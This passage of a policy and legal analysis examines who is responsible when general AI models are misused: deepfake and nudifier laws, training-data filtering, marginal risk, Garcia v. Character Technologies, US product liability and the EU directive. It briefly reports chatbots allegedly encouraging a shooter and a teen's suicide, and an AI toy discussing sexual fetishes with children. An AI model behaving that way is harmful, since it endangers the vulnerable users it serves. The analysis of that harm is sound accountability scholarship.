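The settlement is small relative to the problem. Briver's two sites had about 5.5 million visits in the first half of 2024, less than 3% of the total visits cited in the complaint, and the penalty comes to about two cents a visit. The closures matter more, because they make undressing software harder to find for people who couldn't run a model themselves. But a site that is inaccessible only in California may still be open elsewhere, and a new operator can use the same free models.

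### Laws on undressing tools

Most laws on sexual deepfakes target the people who make or share them. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent, and requires platforms to remove one within 48 hours of a valid request. A company that only releases a general image model hasn't published the deepfake and doesn't run the platform. In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 dealt with sharing, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating a sexual deepfake of an adult or asking someone else to. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated images identifiable as such, which helps a victim show that an image is fake but doesn't stop anyone from making it.

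Medeiros and colleagues object that the American, British and EU laws overlook the tools and the people who supply them. In their study of posts on 4chan and Reddit from June to November 2025, many users knew about the laws but weren't worried.

Lawmakers have since paid more attention to tools. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban nudification tools. In 2026 the European Parliament backed a ban on "nudifier" systems under the AI Act, with an exception for systems with effective safeguards against making such images.

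Whether rules like these apply to the maker of a general model depends on how they define the tool. A ban on tools designed for abuse would cover someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to undress people in photos, but probably not Stability AI. A rule based on whether a tool has effective safeguards is more demanding. The developer of a hosted model could point to its filters, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to explain why a filter that any user can remove should count. That developer would have a stronger case if it had filtered the training data.

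### Lawful nudity and replacement models

Removing all nudity from the training data also affects people who would do no harm with it, such as a painter who wants studies of the human body or a medical school that wants illustrations of a breast examination. Users complained about losing artists' styles in Stable Diffusion 2.0, but Mostaque said that this was due to changes in the datasets. According to an article by the financial company Mercury, he said the company had removed sexual content mainly to make it harder to produce sexual images of children. A model that has learned what children look like and what naked adults look like may be able to combine the two, so removing only the illegal images isn't enough to prevent this. Neither Mercury nor Kamachee and colleagues describe any complaints about medical uses, and a medical school would want carefully checked pictures anyway.

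Mostaque also pointed out that anyone could retrain the model on images that suited them. One group, Unstable Diffusion, was raising $25 million to train it on 75 million explicit images. But if retraining is easy enough that the painter loses little, an abuser can restore the ability the filter removed just as easily. The harder retraining is, the more people the filter protects and the more the painter loses.

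Moderation by hosts can improve this trade-off. If a base model can't produce nudity, someone has to make and share an altered version that can. A host can then keep a version made for life drawing and delete one made for undressing people in photographs. If the base model can already produce nudity, there may be no altered version to delete. Filtering is therefore more useful when hosts enforce their rules, and the archive sites make it less useful.

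The other objection is that abusers will use a different model, and they often have. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues wrote, so users who wanted to avoid the filter in version 2.0 had an easy alternative. When Flux came out in August 2024, people quickly adapted it too, and by December, 44.3% of the Flux add-ons on Civitai were meant to depict real people.

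Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it, because extra effort deters some people even if it doesn't stop everyone. Evidence from the 4chan board only partly supports their view. Many users couldn't make deepfakes themselves and had to ask others, which shows that difficulty does hold people back. But a small group of skilled users met those requests, and the most prolific produced 780 items. A filter that deters beginners may therefore achieve little if they can all ask the same expert.

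The argument about replacements is also much weaker for the first open model with a new ability, because abusers have nothing comparable to use instead. Few organisations can afford to train such a model, so each one's choice of data matters a lot. Stability AI was in that position with photorealistic images in August 2022, and it introduced its filter three months later, after people had already downloaded the unfiltered version.

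## The moral case for and against holding original developers responsible

Suppose a man uses a photo app built on Stable Diffusion to make a fake nude of a colleague. Stability AI released the model without filtering nudity out of its training data, the app's developer chose not to block such requests, and the man typed the prompt. All three helped cause the picture, but whether all three are to blame and whether a court could hold any of them liable are separate questions.

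### Cause, blame and liability

An actor is causally responsible for a harm if the harm depended on something it did. This test is so broad that even the maker of the graphics card that ran the model might meet it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that blame requires fault as well as causation. They also repeat a comparison between a computer and a bullet, which can help to cause a death but cannot be blamed because it intends nothing. By the same reasoning, only the people and organisations behind a model can be to blame for what it does.

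Legal liability does not always follow moral fault. A society may make a company pay because the company has the money or can best explain what happened, even if it did nothing wrong. A company can also be at fault and owe nothing in law. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024) that developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful uses, but they see no legal tool for making them do so.

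### Foreseeability, prevention and profit

One argument for blaming developers is that people should answer for harm they knew their actions would probably lead to. Developers usually know in general terms that some people will misuse their models, although the details can surprise them, as AI Dungeon surprised OpenAI. By this argument, they should answer for some of the misuse. But the moral premise is too broad. A carmaker knows that drivers will kill people with its cars every year, and we don't blame it for each death, though we do if it left out a safety feature that it could easily have fitted.

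That suggests a better argument. Someone who could greatly reduce a serious harm with only a modest sacrifice, and doesn't, is at fault. The original developer could have done this and didn't, so it is at fault.

Whether the developer could have done so depends on the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, safety depends on where and how people use a model and can't be built into the model itself. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful web page. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harmful content is on the page, which the model doesn't have access to, so it would have to refuse to write emails at all to avoid ever writing a phishing email.

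Narayanan and Kapoor treat sexual images of children as an exception, because such images are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They had originally listed non-consensual nudes as well, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. They now say that blocking these images requires blocking all intimate images, and that this is a worthwhile trade-off. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product, and that blanket statements don't help anyone decide where to put them. The two sides are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor agree that training models to refuse some requests is useful. The argument from prevention is therefore strong against the developer of an image generator trained on pornography, but weak against the developer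 of a model that wrote a polite email for a fraudster.

One argument for holding developers responsible is that whoever profits from an activity should help pay for the harm it does, and developers profit from the use of their models. Narayanan and Kapoor endorse this argument. It would apply even to a company that had taken every precaution, so it supports a compensation fund better than it supports blame. It also applies unevenly, since Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 but BigScience gave BLOOM away. A firm that builds on a downloaded model may keep all the money it makes.

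In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) make a related complaint about companies that sell AI as an online service. These providers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will, but disclaim legal responsibility for what happens when customers use it. A provider that claims so much control over its customers can't convincingly deny having any when something goes wrong.

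### Other people's choices, good uses and missing context

A person who freely chooses to do harm is responsible for it. A developer might argue that this choice also relieves everyone earlier in the chain, but that conflicts with how we judge other cases. Dries Buytaert, who founded the website-building software Drupal, discusses several in *Responsibility follows control*. He doesn't think the Drupal project is responsible merely because a fraudster builds a site with its code. But in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone, even though the customer chose to drink.

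The bar is liable because it could see that the customer was drunk. A provider whose classifiers have repeatedly flagged a customer is in much the same position. The developer of a downloadable model is more like a brewery, which knows that some drinkers will drive but never meets them. The developer can still be held responsible for its choice of training data, just as a brewery is responsible for what it puts in its beer.

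Sometimes nobody chose the harm. FoloToy presumably didn't want its teddy bear to discuss sexual fetishes with children, and a child who talks to a toy isn't misusing it. In a case like this, OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that someone else chose the harm, and would have to rely on FoloToy's carelessness instead.

Another defence is that a general-purpose model helps far more people than it harms, and that fewer developers would release such models if they had to answer for every misuse. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that proposed reforms would have this effect on open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe benefits of these models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending confidential data to anyone, and researchers who simulated human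 behaviour online, including toxic speech, needed a model without safety filters.

These benefits are a good reason to release a model, but they don't excuse leaving out a precaution that would preserve nearly all of them. A surgeon who has saved a hundred patients is still at fault for operating on the next one with dirty instruments. The benefits are a much better defence when the precaution would destroy the good uses, as making a model refuse to write emails would.

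Developers can also argue that only the builder of a product knows who will use it and for what. A toymaker, for example, knows that its bear is for three-year-olds. On this view, the builder alone should answer for harms that the developer couldn't anticipate and so couldn't prevent. But builders also have what Cobbe and colleagues call an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can't see. They usually know little about how the developer trained and tested the model. Often no company knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the risk, and that doesn't justify putting all the responsibility on one of them.

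Some ignorance is also easy to avoid. Most of the companies in US PIRG's sign-up test asked nothing of substance, and a company that doesn't ask can't use its ignorance as much of an excuse. Questions won't help when anyone can download the model, but documentation might. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model's creator could bear some of the blame for its misuse if the creator never made clear what the model was for.

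### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of Cooper's co-authors, warned that computers would make it harder to hold anyone to account because so many people contribute to them, a problem known as "many hands". In the case of the fake nude, someone compiled the training pictures, Stability AI released the model, a hobbyist may have fine-tuned it on pornography, a model host distributed the result and a small firm put it in an app. Each can point to somebody who did more, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment.

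A small contribution to a harm does not by itself excuse a developer from blame, even if nobody else's contribution was large. If five people push a parked car until it rolls down a hill into a shop, we would blame all five, although none of them could have moved it alone.

A more useful question is whether each actor handled its own choices properly. Buytaert would hold developers responsible for testing and release, hosts for showing where a model came from, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would also consider what each actor knew and how much it contributed. Under this approach, blaming the man who made the fake nude doesn't reduce the blame on the app's developer, because they did different things wrong.

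Dividing responsibility equally would also be a mistake. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some companies provide only supporting services, such as storage, which don't meaningfully affect the outcome. But a few large providers support many products and deserve particular attention.

Assigning blame by control can leave nobody at fault when someone is hurt. Two companies may each be careful, but their components can interact to create a risk that appears only when people use the product. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes in its discussion of Cobbe and colleagues' paper that this problem of many hands has led some lawyers to argue for liability without fault.

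### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues proposed measuring it by specifying a threat, assessing the existing risk and defences, and then estimating how much risk an open release would add and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. They also said analysts should state their assumptions. They reviewed studies of seven types of misuse and found that most hadn't made this comparison. Using the same framework, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that open models added little risk by finding software flaws automatically but substantial risk by generating non-consensual sexual images. The judgement about software flaws predates models such as Anthropic's Mythos and may no longer hold.

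OpenAI made such a comparison before it released gpt-oss, testing it against open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave added harm more weight than in earlier releases because it couldn't meaningfully intervene afterwards. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with what is already available.

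Marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models, is a sensible guide to whether withholding the model would do any good, but a poor measure of blame. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, referred to marginal risk in their safety policies. Such a company might weaken its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones. The researchers find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also note that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them.

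*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares such a company to a laboratory that excuses its leaks of dangerous viruses because another laboratory leaks them too. A commenter objected to the post's arithmetic with a deliberately simple example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system, and the first such system has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is about 89%, compared with about 86% for two developers, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

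The author accepted that the original calculation was too naive. But the commenter's figures also show a problem with holding developers responsible only for marginal risk. Each of the three developers adds less than three points, so together they would answer for less than nine, and nobody would answer for the other 80.

Several releases could each add a small, seemingly acceptable risk but together be very dangerous, so the *International AI Safety Report* recommends deciding how much total risk is tolerable before judging any one addition.

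### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026. Nvidia organised an open letter, which Microsoft published on its website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can examine, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

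The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This would spare developers from rules based on speculation, but it is an awkward standard for a release that nobody can reverse, because the harm may be demonstrated too late. The letter also contains no proposal for who should be held responsible for the harm.

Anthropic hadn't signed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon,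 while a defence would take years.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. That is a reason to check Anthropic's claims carefully, but many signatories, such as the hosting company Fireworks AI, also have a financial interest. The main disagreement is over a factual question, whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given release, and the answer could differ between cybersecurity and biology. Amodei is right that testing this would be better than assuming an answer.

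Buytaert, who supports open weights, would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to.

His second condition may be easier to meet for large models than for small ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects the objection that a ban would leave only outlaws with the models, arguing that even outlaws would need a model host or a cloud company, and that a US ban could reach both. That is plausible for a model as large as Kimi K3, which few people could run at home, but much less so for image generators, because people can still get many banned ones from archive sites.

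### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the "least cost avoider" principle, which makes whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply responsible for preventing it. Who can do so most cheaply depends on what everyone else does.

Suppose 200 products are built on one model, and without safeguards they would together cause an expected $10 million of harm, spread evenly among them. For $1.5 million, the original developer can add a source filter to the model, which prevents half the harm in every product that keeps it. Each builder can add a product filter for $15,000, which prevents 80% of any harm the source filter doesn't prevent. The table shows the value of the harm prevented minus the cost of the filters.

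| | Source filter only | Product filters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 builders comply | $3.5 million | **$5 million** | $4.5 million |
| 100 comply; the rest add no filter but keep the source filter | $3.5 million | $2.5 million | **$4 million** |
| 100 comply; the rest add no filter and strip out the source filter | $1 million | **$2.5 million** | $1.5 million |

If every builder complies, product filters cost $3 million and prevent $8 million of harm. Because they already catch most of what a source filter would block, adding one would prevent only another $1 million of harm, which is less than it costs.

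If only half comply, the source filter is worth adding because it also works in the careless builders' products. Together, the two types of filter prevent $7 million of harm for $3 million. With these figures, the developer should add its filter whenever more than 25 of the 200 products would otherwise have none. But if the careless builders can remove it, the source filter protects only products that already have their own filter and is no longer worth its cost.

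A hosted model is closer to the second row, and an open-weight model with a removable filter is closer to the third. A model trained on filtered data falls somewhere between them, since a builder can undo the filtering only by retraining the model.

The number of products also matters. If the same $10 million of harm came from 1,000 products, product filters would cost $15 million, more than the harm, while the source filter would cost the same as before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that a flaw in a leading provider's model could quickly spread to every application built on it. One repair by that provider could save thousands of builders from making their own.

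The example omits the harmless requests that filters block, and it is based on the assumption that every product is equally dangerous. A regulator would do better to start with the talking toys than with the spreadsheet assistants. Nobody has reliable figures for most of these harms, and the party that could most easily prevent a harm may not be the one at fault.

The totals also don't show who bears the harm. When every builder complies, leaving out the source filter saves the developer $1.5 million and does $1 million of harm to victims. The total is $500,000 better, but the developer gets the saving, and the victims may never have used any of the products. The developer could compensate them in full and still come out ahead. If it doesn't, it saves money at their expense. Even if it does, money may not be enough for someone whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her.

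## When courts can hold the original developer liable

A victim seeking compensation from an original developer has to bring the claim under an existing area of law. In the United States the main options are negligence and product liability, which judges developed with cars, drugs and machines in mind. The most important ruling on a company that allegedly supplied technology for someone else's chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in which the alleged supplier was Google. The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to cover software, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

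### Negligence

A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury.

State law determines when a duty exists. In Florida, as Judge Anne Conway explained in *Garcia*, anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce that risk if they are in a position to control it. The provider of a hosted model can usually control the risk, but the developer of an open-weight model no longer can after release. A victim would therefore do better to challenge the developer's earlier choice of training data and its decision to publish the weights.

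A developer is careless if it falls short of what a reasonable developer would have done. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake made with the first Stable Diffusion could point out that OpenAI had already removed explicit pictures from DALL-E 2's training data. Stability AI could cite its licence and its filter in its defence, but a jury might give little weight to a filter that users could easily adjust.

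To prove causation, the victim has to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the developer's carelessness, which is difficult if the abuser could just as easily have used another model. The harm must also have been a foreseeable result of that carelessness. Another person's deliberate crime can relieve the developer of liability, but usually not if the risk of that type of crime is what made the developer's conduct careless.

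OpenAI is relying on foreseeability in a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. A company that had only supplied the model for another firm's chatbot would usually know even less about the user. Stability AI would find it harder to make this argument about deepfakes, because people were making sexual fakes of celebrities before it released anything.

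### Product liability

Under strict product liability, the victim has to show that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. Whether a generative model is a product, and whether it is defective, are both open to dispute.

US courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court applied this rule to reject a claim that the ideas in video games, films and internet material had led someone to kill. But a Florida trial court held in 2022 that Lyft's app was a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who blamed the app's design, rather than any idea it expressed, for distracting the driver.

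Conway drew the same line in *Garcia*. She treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. This line is hard to apply to a chatbot, because its design determines what it says. If a toy teaches a child to light matches, her parents could complain about the words or about the lack of a filter for children. Their lawyer would choose the lack of a filter, because that complaint concerns the design. Google has challenged this approach in another case, over a man's suicide. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability claims.

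There are two common tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, a design is defective if a safer one would have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. This test is close to the moral argument from prevention, so it too counts much more heavily against the developer of an image generator trained on pornography than against the developer of a model that wrote a fraudster's email.

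John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, opposes strict liability for AI. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes his argument that courts see the harm in front of them but not AI's benefits to everyone else, so they may discourage systems that do more good than harm. This is a serious objection to making developers pay for every injury, but it is weaker against the second test for defects, which requires the court to consider the expense and other drawbacks of a safer design, including any useful features it would lose.

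### Makers of component parts

A downstream developer's product may contain a model as a desk fan contains a motor. If one company makes a motor with no defects and another puts it in a fan with no guard, the motor's maker normally isn't liable when the fan cuts someone's fingers. It would be liable if a defect in the motor caused the injury, or if it had taken a substantial part in fitting the motor into the fan's design and this had made the fan dangerous.

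The rule spares suppliers from becoming experts in everything their customers make, and this reasoning applies well to general-purpose models. If a model's answer is dangerous only because it comes from a teddy bear, the developer can argue that the bear's maker chose the wrong component or left out a safeguard.

The rule protects developers less when the component is dangerous in almost any product. An image model that readily produces sexual pictures of children is defective whether it goes into a photo app or a greeting-card service. Developers also risk liability when they work closely with a customer, although courts have allowed suppliers to cooperate a good deal. In 2006, a Florida federal court found that designing seats together with Saturn did not by itself mean a company had substantially participated in integrating them into Saturn's cars.

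### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months in intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional people and celebrities. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

By Garcia's account, Google's involvement began before Character Technologies existed. The company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. That November they left and founded the company. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was "invented and initially built at Google". In 2023 Google began supplying the company with specialised computing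 services in exchange for a note convertible into shares. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model and rehired both founders.

Google said it was only an investor and a service provider and that the app contained none of its proprietary technology. It asked Conway to dismiss the claims before hearing any evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025 Conway allowed nearly all of them to proceed, including the claim that Google had made a component of the app. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

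Conway explained that Google wouldn't be a component maker if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. This should reassure a research group whose published method others copy. It is less reassuring for a group that publishes weights, because a firm that uses them puts the group's own work into its product. Garcia's claim survived because she also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design.

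Garcia relied largely on Google's computing services to show that it took a substantial part in integrating its models. She said the app "wouldn't be a product" without those services. Conway accepted this argument, which is the weakest part of her reasoning. Every online product needs computers, so most cloud companies could be liable if supplying them counted as helping to design the product. It is also hard to see why renting out processors should count for more than designing car seats together with the carmaker.

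Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it; ignoring warning signs isn't enough. Conway thought Google might have had that knowledge because its own staff had studied the dangers of its models. In 2023, the Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for terrorists' use of a service open to everyone. Conway contrasted this with Google's help, which was tailored to Character Technologies. By this reasoning, a model provider that gives a toymaker an ordinary account probably isn't helping enough to be liable, but one that builds a custom version for a toy it knows to be dangerous might be liable.

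The negligence claim also survived. Conway reasoned that the "Defendants" had released the app and were in a position to control the risk, but did not separately consider whether Google could control it. A supplier in a later case would have good reason to insist that the court do so.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that the defendants could raise their users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the words were speech.

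Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it "historic" that Google could be liable as a maker of component parts. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson replied that the company had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". No jury decided whether Google was liable. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reports that the settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

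The ruling is one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and other judges don't have to follow it. The facts were also unusual. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes a product that was developed inside Google, spun out and then partly brought back. Few customers of OpenAI or Moonshot have a history like that with their supplier.

However, most of those customers use a model that the supplier undoubtedly made, whereas Google denied making the model in its case. A victim suing OpenAI over a product that runs on its API could easily prove that OpenAI had supplied a component. It would be harder to show that the model was defective or that OpenAI had helped to design the product.

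Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney's opening bid for the company's assets was $20 million. Anyone with a new claim against the company might recover very little, which shows why victims want to hold a supplier as rich as Google liable.

### Lawsuits after Garcia

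The best-known later suits mostly concern companies' own chatbots, so they leave the liability of model suppliers unclear. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated at least nine suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Rulings in those cases could settle whether a language model is a product under California law. They wouldn't need to decide who is liable when one company makes the model and another makes the product that uses it, because OpenAI makes both.

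Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) describes a suit over ChatGPT, brought by the victim's estate after a murder-suicide, that also names Microsoft as a defendant. Microsoft invests in OpenAI and sells its models, so the case might help show how close a business partner must be to share liability. But it doesn't involve a model developer whose customer built the harmful product.

Developers may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that Conway didn't address it. A chatbot's answer may not count as other people's content, because the model composes it. The court in *Bouck*, a social media advertising case, let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content.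 Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this too was an early ruling that doesn't bind other courts. If they follow it, Section 230 will do little to protect a company whose model writes the harmful words.

### Disclaimers and indemnities

Original developers try to limit these risks by contract, using disclaimers and indemnities. For example, Stable Diffusion's licence has an "as is" clause, and under the Llama 4 licence downstream developers promise to cover claims against Meta.

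Neither clause stops an injured outsider from suing, because the outsider never agreed to it. For example, a child who burns her hand after talking to a toy has no contract with the model's developer. Even a child who has clicked "I agree" may be able to cancel the agreement, since US law generally lets minors withdraw from contracts. Garcia did this on her son's behalf for any contract he had made with the defendants.

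An indemnity can still change who ends up paying if the firm that gave it has the money to honour it. Suppose a court awards a child $3 million and finds the toymaker 70% at fault and the model's developer 30%, but the toymaker has only $400,000.

If each defendant is liable for the whole award, the child can collect all $3 million. The toymaker pays its $400,000, and the developer pays the remaining $2.6 million. An indemnity from the toymaker does not help the developer, because the toymaker has no money left.

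An indemnity can reduce what a victim recovers even though she isn't bound by it. In Florida each defendant normally owes only its own share of the damages. Without an indemnity, the developer pays $900,000 and the toymaker pays the $400,000 it has, so the child receives $1.3 million. With one, the developer can demand its $900,000 back from the toymaker, which also owes the child $2.1 million. If a bankruptcy court divided the toymaker's $400,000 in proportion to these debts, the developer would get $120,000 and the child would receive only $1.18 million in total.

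Requiring the toymaker to carry insurance would better protect both the child and the developer. If the toymaker had a $3 million policy that covered the claim, the child would receive the full award, and there would be money to back the developer's indemnity.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software was a product. Under the new directive, software is a product whether it is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud, so a hosted model is covered as well as one inside a toy. According to the directive's introduction, companies that develop software, including providers of AI systems, count as manufacturers.

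The introduction excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". The developer of an open-weight model seems unlikely to succeed in arguing that a file of numbers is only information, because those numbers determine the model's output when someone runs it. The argument would also be awkward for a developer that claims copyright in its weights by comparing them to a computer program.

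A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every care. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, and courts must consider the needs of its intended users, such as small children. Victims can claim for physical injury, for medically recognised psychological harm, and for some damage to property and data. A child who was briefly upset by a toy's sexual remarks would probably have no claim, but one who developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder might.

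If a manufacturer puts a defective component in its product or agrees to its inclusion, the component's maker is liable alongside the manufacturer. Each owes the victim the full amount, and neither can limit that liability by contract. The companies can then dispute their shares between themselves, but a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from that firm.

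In the EU, a component maker has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The American rule is similar, but the burden of proof differs. In the United States, the victim has to show that the component was defective or that its maker took a substantial part in the integration. In the EU too, she must show that the component was defective, but its maker has to prove that the finished product's design was to blame.

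Manufacturers can also escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. A company that keeps control of its software can't use this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The provider of a hosted model can therefore be held liable for such defects for as long as it runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model could use the defence if a toymaker had trained the safeguards out of its copy.

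The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. A victim who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant material, such as test results and conversation logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that type of injury or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim may have to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

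Free and open-source software is exempt from the EU Product Liability Directive if its developer created or supplied it outside commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity, even without payment. A university group that posts a model for anyone to use should be exempt. Moonshot is much less certain to be exempt for Kimi K3, because it also sells access to the model.

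It is also unclear which open-weight models count as open-source software. The exemption is meant for software whose source code people can freely see, use, change and share, so the dispute over whether a model qualifies if its training data is secret or its licence forbids some uses could end up in court. A developer that wants the exemption has a reason to choose Apache 2.0 over a RAIL, even if it would prefer to forbid harmful uses.

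The exemption doesn't cover a company that puts free software into a product it sells. If the software makes the product defective, that company is liable, but the developer is not.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country is late, a victim there probably can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, because directives bind governments. Toys that were already on the market stay under the older rules, so courts will need some time to settle the questions about models.

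### A talking owl and a box of matches

Suppose a toymaker sells a talking owl in Florida and Ireland for children aged four and over. In early 2027 a five-year-old asks it how people light candles, and the owl explains how to strike a match. She finds matches in a kitchen drawer and burns her hand badly. Assume that Ireland has implemented the directive by then and that the owl reached the Irish market after the new rules began to apply.

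In one version of the story, the owl runs on a hosted model, and the toymaker told the provider it was making a children's toy. In the other, the toymaker downloaded a free open-weight model and runs it unchanged on rented servers.

| Possible defendant | Best defence in Florida | Best defence in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Toymaker | The parents left matches within reach and should bear part of the fault | The owl was as safe as people are entitled to expect |
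| Developer of the hosted model | The model wasn't defective, and the developer didn't help design the owl | The defect was in the owl's design |
| Developer of the open-weight model | The same, and it had no control over the owl | The model was free, open source and non-commercial |
| Company renting out the servers | It provided a routine service | It supplied no defective part of the owl |
| Shop | The same as the toymaker's, since sellers can also be strictly liable | It has identified the toymaker or its own supplier |

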